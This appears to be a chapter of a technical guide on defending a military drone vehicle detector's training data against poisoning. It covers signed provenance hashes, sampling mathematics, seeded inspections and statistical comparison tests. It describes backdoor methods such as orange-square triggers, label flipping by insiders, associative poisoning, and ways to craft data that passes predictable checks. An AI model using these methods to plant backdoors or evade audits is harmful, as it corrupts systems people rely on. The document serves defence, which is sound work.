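A provenance record describes where an item came from and what has happened to it since. For one of the detector's images, it might list the drone and camera, the person who transferred the file, the script that cropped it and the annotator who labelled it, with hashes from before and after each change. *Atlas* (2025) links these records by putting the hash of each input's record into the record of the output, so an investigator can trace a finished model back to its original data. It can also link each retraining cycle to the one before. If investigators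 later learn that an intruder used one annotator's account, they can retrieve every image handled through that account.

Few suppliers may be able to provide records this complete. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) describes full tracking of a dataset's changes as still in development. Agencies from seven other countries co-signed its guidance, which it last revised in March 2026.

### Who should hold the keys

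The NSA wants the original data signed, and each later revision signed by the person who made it. This makes changes traceable, but an annotator's key should not be enough to approve a whole version. It would be sensible for annotators and engineers to sign their own changes, for a custodian outside the development team to review the list of changes and sign the root, and for a third office to keep the log. If the root needs two signatures, a corrupt custodian can't approve a tampered version alone.

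The US standards agency NIST (2026) applies the same principle to access in a draft outline of security controls for predictive AI, under which users, services, models and pipelines should each have only the access they need. The draft also lists provenance, integrity checks and automated responses to integrity violations as candidate controls. Its two example systems predict equipment failures and screen job applicants, so a weapons programme would have to adapt the outline.

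### The check before training

Berghoff, who works at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, puts the signature check first, because until it has passed, the root could be one the attacker supplied. The checker then recomputes the root from the stored records, and finally hashes the data files and compares them with those records. Dahme's software checks the root before it loads any data and stops if there is a mismatch. Training may take days and read each image many times, so an intruder could still swap files after the check unless the training uses a read-only copy.

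### What the 2025 guidance asks for

NSA published *AI Data Security* on 22 May 2025. In its announcement, NSA (2025) called the document critically relevant to the Defense Department, operators of national security systems and the defence industry, and encouraged them to adopt its practices, which are voluntary.

NSA wants organisations to check a dataset for malicious or inaccurate material before taking it in, and to sign it at that point. They should then keep it in a signed, append-only database where feasible. If somebody permanently crops, resizes or flips an image, they should add the result as a new entry with a note of the change. Each time they open the database for a training run, they should check its certificate. If the check fails, they should abort the training and audit the whole database for changes. A saved hash tree would make that audit much faster, because it shows which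 items differ.

For datasets that consist of web addresses, NSA asks curators to publish a hash of every raw item. It asks users to check each item they download against its hash and discard any that don't match. Curators should also download the material again periodically and remove or flag anything that has changed. This could expose the purchase of an expired domain before many users download from it.

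NSA also suggests requiring suppliers to certify that their datasets and models are free from *known* compromised data. However, a supplier that has never searched for tampering can truthfully certify this.

### When honest files fail

A hash can't distinguish a harmful change from a harmless one. If a website recompresses or resizes an image, the hash changes completely. Carlini and colleagues measured how often this happens with Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3.3 million captioned web images. They had a copy from 2018 and downloaded the images again in 2023. About 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. If all the other changes were harmless, the false-alarm rate was 1.8/2.9, or 62%. Following the advice to discard mismatches would have left a third of the original dataset.

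Perceptual hashes change little or not at all when a picture changes slightly, so using them would keep most of those images. Carlini and colleagues reject perceptual hashes as a defence because an attacker can craft a poisoned image that matches the original's hash.

A programme with its own archive can avoid most of these false alarms by keeping the original files and recording each processed copy separately. If the script that resizes the images always produces the same output from the same file, a checker can run it again on an original and compare the result with the stored copy. Software updates can alter that output slightly, so the programme also has to keep the version of the script it used.

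### Tampering that the check misses

A baseline can't reveal changes to data that its hashes don't cover. Dahme's experiment shows the damage an attacker could do by changing only labels. In a dataset of about 9,600 recordings of vehicles at road junctions in Melbourne, Dahme changed the labels of 48 trucks to "car", and the resulting model classified 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars. In comparing defences, Dahme credits hashes of the spectrograms (the images of sound on which the model trained) with catching this attack. That appears to be a mistake, because the attack leaves the recordings and spectrograms unchanged, so a hash would have to include the label to catch it.

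The size of the effect is less certain. The 48 recordings were about a quarter of the trucks in the training set, so the attack was large for that class. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up 2.7% of the data, so misclassifying nearly all of them should have lowered accuracy by more than two percentage points. The model trained on clean labels may therefore have already been misclassifying many trucks.

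Leaving out the metadata is also risky, because developers use it to choose which images enter training.

An insider with signing rights can change the data and still pass the check. Suppose the custodian of the vehicle dataset falsifies 250 labels, computes a new root and signs it. The signature is valid and every file matches. But the log still contains the previous root, and comparing the two versions shows every item that changed. If annotators made 1,000 honest corrections in the same quarter, the false labels make up one in five of the 1,250 changes, compared with one in 400 across the whole dataset. A reviewer who looks through the changes therefore has a good chance of noticing the false labels, provided the reviewer doesn't answer to the custodian.

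The most important limit of these checks is that they can't detect poisoning that happened before the programme recorded its baseline. A matching hash shows only that the data hasn't changed since then. Berghoff states this plainly, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that hashes and signatures don't reveal changes made before publication. Dahme is less careful, calling cryptographic records and signatures the only reliable defences even though a compromised labelling contractor, which Dahme counts among the possible attackers, could sign false labels on delivery.

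If an intruder changes 250 of the vehicle detector's labels after acceptance, the root no longer matches, and the list of item hashes identifies all 250. If the delivery already contains 250 tampered images, the programme hashes and signs them with the rest, and they pass every later check. Data that has not changed since acceptance will match whether or not it was poisoned before delivery, so a match does not make such poisoning less likely.

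Taking the baseline earlier narrows this gap. Berghoff notes that the same methods can protect sensor data on its way to the training set. If each drone signed its images as it took them, and the contractor later pasted orange squares onto them, the altered images would no longer match their signatures. But if the squares were on real lorries and the contractor only mislabelled the images, the images would still match, and the labels would already be false when the contractor first signed them.

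## How many items to sample, and how often

Hash checks can't detect tampering that happened before delivery, so somebody has to look at the images and labels. Assuming 5 megabytes per image, the vehicle detector's dataset is 500 gigabytes, which a computer reading 500 megabytes a second can hash in about 17 minutes. An inspector who spends 30 seconds on each image needs 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks. Relabelling the images takes at least as long. Fully checking data in a remote store also takes a lot of resources, because the store has to read all of it and, if the owner doesn't trust the store's calculations, send it back as well.

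A programme has to rely on a random sample for this kind of work. NSA asks organisations to audit their training data regularly but doesn't give a sample size, so each programme has to work one out.

### The chance of finding at least one tampered image

Finding a single tampered image is enough reason to search the rest of the set. The useful measure of a sample is therefore its detection probability, the chance that it exposes at least one tampered item when the set contains any.

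Suppose that K of N images are tampered and an inspector draws n at random, never the same one twice. The first image is clean with probability (N − K)/N. If it is, N − K − 1 of the remaining N − 1 images are clean, so the second is clean with probability (N − K − 1)/(N − 1), and so on. Multiplying these n fractions gives the chance that the whole sample is clean, and therefore

P(detect) = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

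where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For the vehicle detector, N is 100,000 and K is 250. A sample of 100 images has a 22% chance of including a tampered one, and a sample of 1,000 has a 92% chance. Reaching 95% takes about 1,190 images, or ten hours of inspection, and 99% takes about 1,820.

These figures assume that the inspector recognises every tampered image. If the inspector recognises only a share r of them, called the recognition rate, each draw exposes the tampering with probability rK/N, and

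P(detect) ≈ 1 − (1 − rK/N)ⁿ

The formula is approximate because it assumes each image is returned to the pile before the next is drawn. With a recognition rate of one in five, it gives a sample of 5,990 images for a 95% chance of detection, while the exact calculation gives about 5,960. Either sample takes about 50 hours to check.

The table shows the sample needed for 95% detection in a set of 100,000 images, rounded up to the next ten.

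| Tampered images | Inspector recognises all | Inspector recognises half | Inspector recognises one in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,820 | 11,630 | 29,080 |
| 250 | 1,190 | 2,380 | 5,960 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 600 | 1,500 |

Larger datasets are harder to check if an attacker needs no more tampered images for a large dataset than for a small one. With 250 tampered images among a million, even an inspector who recognises every tampered image in the sample needs to check about 11,900. If detectors are like Souly and colleagues' language models in needing a fixed number, a programme that enlarges its dataset must enlarge its samples in proportion.

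### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose an inspector who misses nothing examines 1,000 images and finds no tampering. To see what this excludes, set the chance of a clean sample to 5% and solve for the tampered share p:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

If an inspector finds no tampering in a random sample of 1,000 images from a set of 100,000, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of the set, or 300 images, has been tampered with. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. The 250 images with orange squares are below it, and a sample of 1,000 would miss all of them about 8% of the time. If the inspector recognises only one tampered image in five, the limit rises to 1.5%, or 1,500 images.

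The 95% means that a set with 300 or more tampered images would yield a clean sample at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean that a set with a clean sample has a 95% chance of containing fewer than 300, because that chance also depends on how likely tampering was beforehand.

Sampling is a poor way to rule out very small attacks. An inspector would have to examine about 25,900 images, more than a quarter of the set, to rule out as few as ten tampered ones.

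### Tampering that inspectors can't recognise

Inspectors should usually notice a false label on a clear picture of a civilian lorry. But they will see little or nothing wrong with clean-label poisoning, whether it uses squares painted on real trucks or the hidden watermarks that NSA warns about.

In these cases r is close to zero. If r is exactly zero, the formula gives a detection probability of zero for any n. A programme could inspect every month for ten years without finding anything, and the accumulated clean samples would create false confidence.

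An average recognition rate can also be misleading. The figure of 5,960 images assumes that inspectors have an independent one-in-five chance of recognising each tampered image. But an attacker would probably make all 250 images by the same method. Suppose that inspectors spot every image made by one method in five and none made by the other four, and that the attacker is equally likely to use any of them. The average is still one in five, but the detection probability cannot exceed 20%, however large the sample. It is therefore better to estimate r separately for each tampering method of concern.

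A second look at the same image helps only if the first inspector missed the tampering by chance. If each look independently has a 20% chance of detecting tampering, two looks at a tampered image have a 36% chance (1 − 0.8²), so the second look adds 16 percentage points. Inspecting a new image instead is slightly better, because if that image was tampered with, the look has a 20% chance of detecting it. Neither a second look nor a new image helps if the tampering is invisible.

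### Measuring the recognition rate

The most direct way to estimate r is to seed the sample with images that the programme has altered itself. Suppose a test team adds 50 altered images to an inspector's queue and the inspector reports ten of them. The estimate is

r ≈ 10/50 = 20%

With so few seeds, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 34%. For the vehicle detector, the sample needed for 95% detection could therefore be between 3,500 and 11,900 images. The programme can narrow the range by adding a few seeds every month and pooling the results.

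Seeds should imitate the attacks that the programme fears, because catching crude false labels does not show that inspectors can catch faint patterns. Inspectors must not be able to recognise seeds by their file names or dates. Inspectors who see a seed every few minutes may also look harder than those who see one tampered image in 400, which would make the estimate of r too high. Most importantly, the seeds must stay out of training. The test team should add them only to the inspection queue, never to the dataset, and keep a list so that somebody can confirm their removal.

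Blind double labelling doesn't require altered images. Two people label the same sample without seeing the delivered labels or each other's answers, and a third person settles every disagreement. Hiding the delivered label matters because a hurried inspector may simply agree with it. If the first person catches a of the false labels, the second catches b, and m appear in both lists, then

r₁ ≈ m/b, r₂ ≈ m/a, total false labels ≈ ab/m

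For example, if the first person catches 30 false labels and the second catches 24, with 12 in common, their recognition rates are about 50% and 40%. The sample contains an estimated 60 false labels. Together they have found 42, so about 18 remain.

The calculation assumes that the two people make mistakes independently. But both are likely to miss the same blurred or half-hidden vehicles, which makes the estimated rates too high and the estimated total too low. Most of the false labels will also be honest mistakes, and false labels planted by a clever attacker may be harder to spot. Double labelling is good for measuring how carefully people work, but only seeds can test whether they catch a particular attack.

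### Spot checks on stored data

When computers do the checking, recognizing tampered items is no longer a problem. Sampling can still be useful if someone else stores the data. The owner could ask the storage provider for a hash of the whole file, but a dishonest provider could save the correct hash, change the data and keep sending the saved hash.

Ateniese, Burns and colleagues (2007), in *Provable Data Possession at Untrusted Stores*, devised a way round this that doesn't require the owner to download the file. Before uploading it, the owner divides it into blocks and computes a tag for each one, using the block's contents and a secret key. The store receives the blocks and the tags. Later the owner sends a challenge naming a random selection of blocks, and the store combines those blocks and their tags into a short proof. This works because anyone can combine tags without the key:

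tag(b₁) combined with tag(b₂) = tag(b₁ + b₂)

The owner then uses the key to check whether the combined tag matches the combined blocks. Since the selection changes each time, the store can't prepare the answer in advance.

*Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, the longer journal version, gives an example with 10,000 blocks, 1% of them corrupted. Checking 460 random blocks detects the damage with a probability above 99% (99.1% by the exact formula). If the corrupted share stays at 1%, 460 blocks are enough for practically any larger file. The challenge and the response are each slightly more than one kilobit. In the team's tests, a sampled check of a 64-megabyte file took about 0.4 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds for a check of every block. These tests used the faster of the team's two schemes, which gives a weaker guarantee, and ran on a Pentium IV computer.

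The 1% figure matters more than the speed, because 460 checks can easily miss smaller changes. If only one of the 10,000 blocks is corrupt, they have a 4.6% chance of finding it, and Ateniese and colleagues say that simple spot checks are unsatisfactory for such small changes. Tampering with labels is one of these. The team's test files had 4-kilobyte blocks, and at that size the vehicle dataset would have about 122 million blocks. Changing 250 labels would alter at most a few hundred of them, so checking 460 random blocks would have roughly a 0.1% chance of finding the tampering. If an intruder replaced 250 whole images instead, the same check would catch it 68% of the time. It therefore makes sense to hash the small label and metadata files in full and use spot checks only for the much larger image files.

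The journal version also adds an error-correcting code, which stores extra blocks from which the owner can rebuild damaged ones. An attack then succeeds only if it does damage that the code can't repair and the spot check also misses it:

P(attack) = P(damage) × (1 − P(detect))

Check blocks let the owner repair a small attack, and sampling easily detects a large one. In one configuration, the team added 12 check blocks to every 128 blocks of data, which takes 9.4% more storage, and sampled 1,188 of the file's 128,000 blocks in each audit. The owner encrypts and shuffles the check blocks so that an attacker can't tell which blocks protect each other. The team calculated that no attack on this file had more than a one in ten billion chance of success. However, the check blocks preserve whatever the owner originally stored, including 250 false labels if the contractor delivered them.

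### Where to look

In simple random sampling, every image has the same chance of selection. With a sample of 1,190, each tampered image has a 1.19% chance of being inspected, whether the attacker scattered the images through the set or put them all in one delivery.

Stratified sampling divides the set into groups, for example by supplier, annotator or label, and takes a random sample from each. It greatly reduces the work when evidence already points to one group. Suppose security staff learn that an intruder used one annotator's account, and that all 250 tampered images are among the 5,000 that passed through it. One in 20 of those images is tampered, so a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one tampered image.

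Without a lead on which supplier to check, stratifying requires practically as many images as simple random sampling: 59 from each of 20 such groups comes to 1,180, compared with 1,190. Stratifying still ensures that no supplier is under-sampled by chance. A simple random sample of 1,190 might include anywhere from about 45 to 75 images from a group of 5,000.

The set can also be divided by label. All 250 lorries are among the 20,000 images labelled "military truck", so a sample of 237 from that group would be enough. But a programme that checked only that group would miss an attack in which the contractor labels military trucks as civilian lorries.

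Risk-weighted sampling inspects a larger share of the items in the groups that seem most dangerous. Suppose the programme uses half of its 1,190 inspections on a distrusted supplier's 5,000 images and the other half on the remaining 95,000. If 250 of that supplier's images have been tampered with, the programme is virtually certain to find at least one. If the attacker knows the plan and puts the 250 tampered images among the other 95,000, the probability of detection is 79%, compared with 95% if the inspected images were chosen at random from all 100,000.

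Ateniese and colleagues found that, for file storage, when the attacker knows the plan, the auditor does best to spread the checks in proportion to the size of each part of the file. The same reasoning applies to images if the attacker can tamper anywhere and tampering is equally damaging in every group. Often neither condition holds. A labelling contractor can alter only the images it handles, and a false "military truck" label may have worse consequences than confusing two kinds of lorry. A reasonable compromise is to sample every group at some minimum rate and add inspections where an attacker has easy access or errors are most dangerous.

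### Keeping the draw unpredictable

It is safe for the attacker to know how many images the programme will inspect from each group, but not which ones. An inspector who takes every 84th image gets a sample of about 1,190, but an insider who knows this can put the tampered images between the inspected ones. A random-number generator gives no protection either if the insider can find out its starting value, because the same value always produces the same selection.

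The custodian should sign the dataset's root hash before anyone draws the sample. If the inspectors choose the images first, an insider can clean up those images before the inspection and restore the tampered versions afterwards. If the hash is already signed, any images swapped in later won't match it.

One way to do this is to have an outside office choose a long random number and log its hash before the custodian signs the root. After the signing, the office reveals the number, and software computes the position of each image to inspect:

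positionⱼ = H(root ‖ number ‖ j) mod N, for j = 1, 2, 3, …

The software skips repeated positions and continues until it has enough images. Anyone can repeat the calculation afterwards and confirm that nobody picked convenient images. The office can't change its number after seeing the root, because the number would no longer match the logged hash.

Using the root alone to choose the sample would be a mistake. An insider who prepares the dataset could make a trivial change to one file, recompute the root and check the resulting sample, repeating this until the sample contained none of the tampered images. With a sample of 1,190, this would take about 20 attempts on average.

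### How often to sample

Many programmes will find it easier to inspect a few images regularly than to spare somebody for a large inspection. If the inspector recognises every tampered image, 100 fresh images a month detect the 250 lorries with a probability of about 22% each month. Over m months the probability is

P(m) = 1 − (1 − 0.22)ᵐ

which reaches about 95% after a year. The images have to be fresh. Looking at the same 100 images 12 times leaves the probability at 22%.

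The total is the same as for a single sample of 1,200, but the tampered set stays in use longer. Finding the first tampered image takes an average of 4.5 monthly checks. With quarterly retraining, the tampering has a 47% chance of surviving three monthly checks and entering the next model, and a 22% chance of lasting six months. With a recognition rate of one in five, the average wait rises to more than 20 months, and the chance of detection within a year falls to 45%.

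A programme that has the capacity for 1,200 inspections should therefore make them before the first training run, when finding tampering can still keep the backdoor out of the model. Later inspections can concentrate on new material, since the baseline protects the accepted images from change. *Dynamic Audit Services for Integrity Verification*, a proposal for outsourced storage, likewise combines random sampling with periodic verification for data that its owners keep updating.

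Timing within the quarter also matters. Suppose tampered images arrive in the last month before retraining. If inspectors check 100 images each month, only the last inspection can catch them, with a probability of 22%. If they instead do the whole quarter's inspection just before retraining, examining 300 images, the probability is 53%. Making the inspection date public doesn't help the attacker as long as the selection of images stays secret.

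A patient attacker could spread tampered images over several deliveries. If 5,000 new images arrive each quarter and 250 in one delivery are tampered, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of detecting the tampering that quarter. If the attacker divides the 250 equally among four quarters, the same sample size gives only a 52% chance each quarter, but still about 95% over the year. By then, several models may have learned from part of the poisoned data. A programme in which suspicious images turn up slowly can recheck earlier deliveries as soon as it finds the first one.

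### Acceptance sampling in military procurement

Armed forces had to decide how many items to inspect in deliveries of ammunition and spare parts long before they bought training data. *New DoD Quality Assurance Practices* (Richter and Lorber, 1994) describes the American history. In the 1920s and 1930s, government inspectors examined every item. In 1942 the US Army published tables that set a sample size for each size of delivery. The armed forces then needed far fewer inspectors, and the quality of what they received improved. A general military standard, MIL-STD-105, followed in 1950, and many other countries adopted it.

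The tables relied on an "acceptable quality level", the share of defects a buyer would tolerate. A plan might accept a delivery with three defects in the sample and reject it with four. Accepting a few defects makes sense for bolts but would be dangerous for training data. A sample of 1,190 images from the vehicle dataset contains three tampered images on average, so a plan that allowed up to three would accept the poisoned set about 65% of the time. A plan that allowed none would accept it 5% of the time.

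The Pentagon moved to accept-on-zero plans from 1987 because, according to Richter and Lorber, the old plans gave Congress and the public the impression that it was willing to pay for defective goods. After the change, contractors and government staff often went back to inspecting every item, at great expense, because they lacked guidance.

Applying the rule literally to labels would cause the same problem. If honest annotators get 1% of labels wrong, a sample of 1,190 contains about 12 honest errors as well as the three tampered images, and no large dataset would pass. The limit of zero has to apply to tampering, not to all errors. Inspectors should therefore record each false label rather than just correct it, and somebody should review them all together, because one lorry with an orange square looks like an oddity, but three among 15 false labels should raise suspicion.

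The 1942 tables also reduced inspection for suppliers with a good record and tightened it for those with a poor one. This saved work at little risk when defects came from causes like worn machine tools, which don't respond to the inspection plan. But a hostile contractor could deliver clean data for a year, earn lighter inspection and then tamper. A good record suggests there will be fewer honest errors, but it is much weaker evidence against a deliberate attack.

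Procurement policy has since moved away from inspecting finished goods. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1916 DOD Preferred Methods for Acceptance of Product* (1996), which is still current, encourages suppliers to control their production processes instead of following prescribed sampling plans. The standards organisation ASTM maintains a civilian guide based on it, last updated in October 2024, which also does away with acceptable quality levels. For training data, process control would mean supervising annotators' work and controlling who can change their files. But the military standard relies on partnership between the Pentagon and its suppliers. If a supplier's staff were tampering with the data, the supplier would be running the controls, so the buyer still needs to inspect a sample that the supplier can't predict.

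## Comparing new data with trusted data

A new delivery has no earlier copy, so the programme has no hash to match it against. It can still compare the delivery with a small set that it has verified itself, with a second source that recorded the same scenes, or with earlier deliveries. Software can run these comparisons on every image, whereas inspectors see only a sample. However, most of the comparisons use totals and averages, which a few hundred tampered images hardly change.

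### Building a trusted reference set

A trusted reference set is a small body of data that the programme has verified independently and compares other data against. For the vehicle detector, it might contain 2,000 images. These shouldn't come from the 100,000 delivered images, because a random sample of 2,000 would almost certainly include some of the tampered ones.

Instead, the programme's own staff should fly the drones, transfer the files and choose the images. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) suggests that defenders randomise when and where they collect data. This also makes it harder for an enemy to put painted vehicles in the right place. Two people then label the 2,000 images blind, which takes each of them about 17 hours at 30 seconds an image.

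The custodian signs the finished set, keeps it away from the people who prepare training data, and never sends it to suppliers. An attacker with a copy could adjust a delivery until it passed every comparison. The programme will need a new version of the set whenever the detector gets a new sensor or moves to a new region.

All this makes the set trustworthy, but it can't prove that the set is clean. Mohus, Li and Yang (2025), in *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning*, consider it unrealistic to assume that guaranteed clean datasets exist. If the reference set is itself poisoned, the consequences depend on how much poison each side contains, because a comparison measures only the difference:

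expected difference ≈ (tampered share of new data − tampered share of reference set) × effect of the tampering

If one contractor labelled both sets and falsified 0.25% of each, the expected difference between them is zero, and collecting more data won't reveal the tampering. If only the reference set is poisoned, clean deliveries look suspicious and staff may throw away good data. Later checks that use the same reference set to define a normal image would have the same fault.

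One safeguard is to have two teams with no common staff or suppliers each build half of the training set, and then compare the halves. This would expose a corrupt annotator in one team, but not an enemy who had painted orange squares on real trucks, because both teams would photograph the same trucks.

### A second source for the same scene

For data crawled from the web, NSA suggests relying on agreement between sources. A developer might trust an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This works if the websites are independent. The sites of the Pravda network all carry the same material, so a developer who only counted websites would trust it.

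A military programme can choose its second source more carefully. Suppose a separate team labels the same 100,000 vehicles using satellite pictures taken at the same time. The two sets of labels will often disagree for innocent reasons. Let b be the number of vehicles that only the contractor calls military trucks, and c the number that only the second team does. If honest mistakes are equally common in both directions, then

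z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

The difference measured in standard deviations is z, and chance alone puts it above 1.96 or below -1.96 about one time in 20. If honest mistakes put 1,000 vehicles in each group and the contractor has falsified 250 labels, b is 1,250, c is 1,000 and z is 5.3, which is strong evidence that something is wrong. If the satellite pictures cover only a tenth of the vehicles, z falls to 1.7. Someone could still look through the 125 vehicles in the first group, about 25 of which would have orange squares.

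Honest mistakes may be more common in one direction than the other. For example, the second team might mistake trucks for lorries more often than lorries for trucks on blurred satellite pictures. The programme should therefore first measure this imbalance on vehicles that its own staff have labelled.

### Comparing label shares

When no second source covers the same vehicles, the programme can only compare how common each label is. The chi-square test does this by setting the observed count O for each label in each set against the count E that would be expected if both sets had the same mix:

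χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Suppose a trusted set of 100,000 images contains 20,000 military trucks. A new, independent set of the same size also contains 20,000, but the contractor relabels 250 civilian lorries as trucks, which raises the share from 20% to 20.25%. The expected count is 20,125 trucks in each set, and χ² comes to 1.94. With two labels, the result is significant at the usual 5% level only above 3.84. Equivalently,

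z = (0.2025 − 0.2) / √(0.20125 × 0.79875 × 2/100,000) ≈ 1.4

Two clean sets would differ by at least this much about 16% of the time, so the difference would not be grounds to suspect the contractor. Comparing hashes of the new set with those of an earlier copy would have found all 250 changes.

A test's statistical power is the probability that it raises an alarm when a real difference exists. The number of real trucks also varies from set to set, so z varies around 1.4 and exceeds 1.96 about 29% of the time, which is the power in this case. The table shows the power for other cases, all with a true truck share of 20%.

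| Relabelled images | New data | Trusted data | Expected z | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 0.3 | 6% |
| 250 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1.4 | 29% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 2.8 | 79% |
| 250 | 5,000 | 100,000 | 8.6 | over 99% |

With a reference set of 2,000 images, the test is practically useless against this attack, since it would raise a false alarm 5% of the time even without tampering. Testing the delivery that contains the tampering on its own helps far more than collecting a larger reference set. For two sets of n images each, with K relabelled images in one, z is roughly K/√(0.32n), so the same 250 relabelled images become harder to detect as the sets grow. The programme should therefore test each delivery, supplier and annotator separately before combining their work.

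These figures assume that the images are independent, which drone images rarely are. If the drone takes ten nearly identical images of every convoy, 5,000 images carry about as much information as 500, and the z of 8.6 falls to 2.7. Staff who ignored this would get many false alarms. Counting convoys or flights is better than counting individual images.

### Comparing single measurements

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares measurements such as brightness, flying height, time of day or the amount of orange in a picture. For every value x, it takes the share F(x) of images that measure x or less, and finds the largest gap between the two sets:

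D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|

For sets of n and m images, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 × √((n + m)/(nm)). For two sets of 100,000, this threshold is 0.0061. Tampering with 250 images (0.25%) in one set can widen the gap by at most 0.0025, however strange those images are, so the test will probably miss them. For a delivery of 5,000 images compared with 100,000 trusted ones, the threshold is 0.020, and 250 tampered images could produce a gap of up to 0.05.

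A programme might test 100 measurements on every delivery. At the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm on clean data would then be

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

if the measurements are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each test then has to reach 0.05%, which means a z of about 3.5 instead of 1.96. The correction costs power. In the example with two sets of 100,000, the chance of noticing the extra trucks falls from 29% to about 2%. Testing a few measurements that an attacker would find hard to leave alone is therefore better than testing everything the database contains.

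### Comparing combinations of features

An attacker can also exploit tests that check only one feature at a time. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, point out that running a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each feature separately misses changes in how features relate to each other.

Mohus and colleagues used this principle to attack image generators. In a set of 121,599 celebrity photographs, they replaced 58% of the pictures so that high cheekbones and the label "male" usually occurred together. The share of pictures with each feature stayed the same, so a test of single features would not have detected the change. The correlation between the two features rose from −0.135 to 0.44 in pictures from one generator trained on the altered set.

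Comparing pairs of features would expose this attack, but Mohus and colleagues consider it infeasible because there are too many pairs. That seems too pessimistic for recorded features, since a hundred of them make only 4,950 pairs, which an ordinary computer can compare quickly. They also point out a more serious difficulty, which is that the attacker can use a feature nobody has recorded.

In the vehicle detector example, this comparison would reveal the link between orange roof markings and the label "military truck" only if somebody had thought to record the markings. If the records included them, all 250 marked vehicles would have that label, whereas a 20% share would be about 50. The z-score for that pair would be above 30, far beyond the 4.4 that the Bonferroni correction requires for 4,950 tests.

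Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, avoids having to choose features by hand. A trained neural network first turns each image or text into a vector, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, so that similar items get similar vectors. A function k, called a kernel, then scores the similarity of any two vectors, usually from 0 to 1. If x and x′ are random items from one set, and y and y′ from the other,

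MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

The MMD is close to zero if items resemble those in the other set as much as those in their own. To see how large a value chance could produce, software can combine the two sets, split them at random many times and recalculate the MMD each time. If fewer than 5% of these splits give a value as large as the original, the difference is statistically significant.

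MMD can in principle detect any difference between two distributions, given enough data and a suitable kernel. With 250 tampered images among 100,000, the amount of data is the problem. *Training Set Camouflage* (2018), a study of disguised training sets, gives a formula for the margin to allow for chance:

margin = √(2K × (n + m)/(nm) × log(1/α))

Here K is the kernel's maximum value and α is the significance level. For two sets of 100,000 images, with K = 1 and α = 0.05, the margin is about 0.011. Tampering with a share ε of one set can raise the true MMD by at most √2 × ε, or about 0.0035 when ε is about 0.25%. Random shuffling gives a less cautious threshold, but the signal would still be weak.

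The test's performance also depends on the kernel. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports that earlier tests with the standard kernel failed to distinguish normal images from images crafted for evasion attacks. The paper's version succeeded with a kernel learned by a neural network and tuned to maximize statistical power. It also adjusts for items that are not independent. This result concerns evasion, so it doesn't show that the same kernel would find poisoned training images.

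### Attackers who know the test

Ordinary statistical tests aren't designed for data that someone has crafted to pass them. In *Keyed Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests*, Cheng, Chu and colleagues (2020) showed how badly the Mann–Whitney test can fail on such data. The test checks whether values in one set tend to rank higher than those in another. They compared a million values drawn from a bell curve centred on zero with a million values that were all either −15 or 15. The test gave a p-value of 0.99, meaning that it found no sign of a difference, because the high and low values cancelled out. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would have detected the difference, so a programme shouldn't rely on a single test.

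Cheng and colleagues propose keeping part of the test secret. Before each comparison, software passes the new and trusted data through several randomly chosen formulas, then tests the results. An attacker can't prepare data to suit these formulas because they don't exist until then. In simulations with 50 values in each set, this usually exposed the false data. However, the values were single made-up numbers, and some formulas gave no protection when the false values were extreme. Cheng and colleagues also warn that an attacker who can watch the model change after each delivery may work out which poisoned data got through.

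MMD has a similar weakness. An attacker who knows which network produces the vectors can craft images whose vectors look ordinary, as Hinder and colleagues note. More generally, Cinà and colleagues observe that researchers have tested few defences against attackers who know how those defences work. But poison that resembles clean data more closely tends to affect the model less, so a test the attacker knows about may still force them to accept a weaker attack.

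### How well comparison has worked in experiments

The most encouraging recent figures come from comparing models instead of raw data. In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) train one model on clean data and another on suspect data. Each model produces a set of plausible labels for an image, and the test flags the image if the two sets have no label in common.

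The researchers tried this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a coloured patch as the trigger. When they poisoned 0.2% of the images, close to the vehicle detector's 0.25%, the test missed 1.2–1.4% of triggered images and wrongly flagged 1% of clean ones. At 0.002%, it missed about 48%, although the backdoor still worked on 69% of triggered images. In a clean-label attack on single chosen images, the test missed only 9% of cases.

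A military programme probably couldn't match these results. The clean data in the patch experiments was the same training set before it was poisoned, and anyone who has that can find the tampered images by comparing hashes. Esfandiari and colleagues say they don't know how much clean data the method needs, and 2,000 reference images may be far too few to train a comparable model. They also poisoned a new random selection of images on every pass through the data, so the total share of images that carried the patch was higher than the reported percentages. A false-alarm rate of 1% would flag about 1,000 clean images in the vehicle dataset along with about 247 tampered ones, and inspectors would have to separate them.

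Tools built to detect drift are less consistent at detecting poisoning. *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of classifiers for networks of connected devices, used a detector called EDDM, which tracks how often a classifier makes mistakes. Under attacks with false labels or added noise, the number of alarms varied widely with the classifier, the type of attack and the amount of poison. A detector of this kind would miss a dormant backdoor, because the backdoor causes no mistakes until it is triggered.

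### Comparing with earlier deliveries

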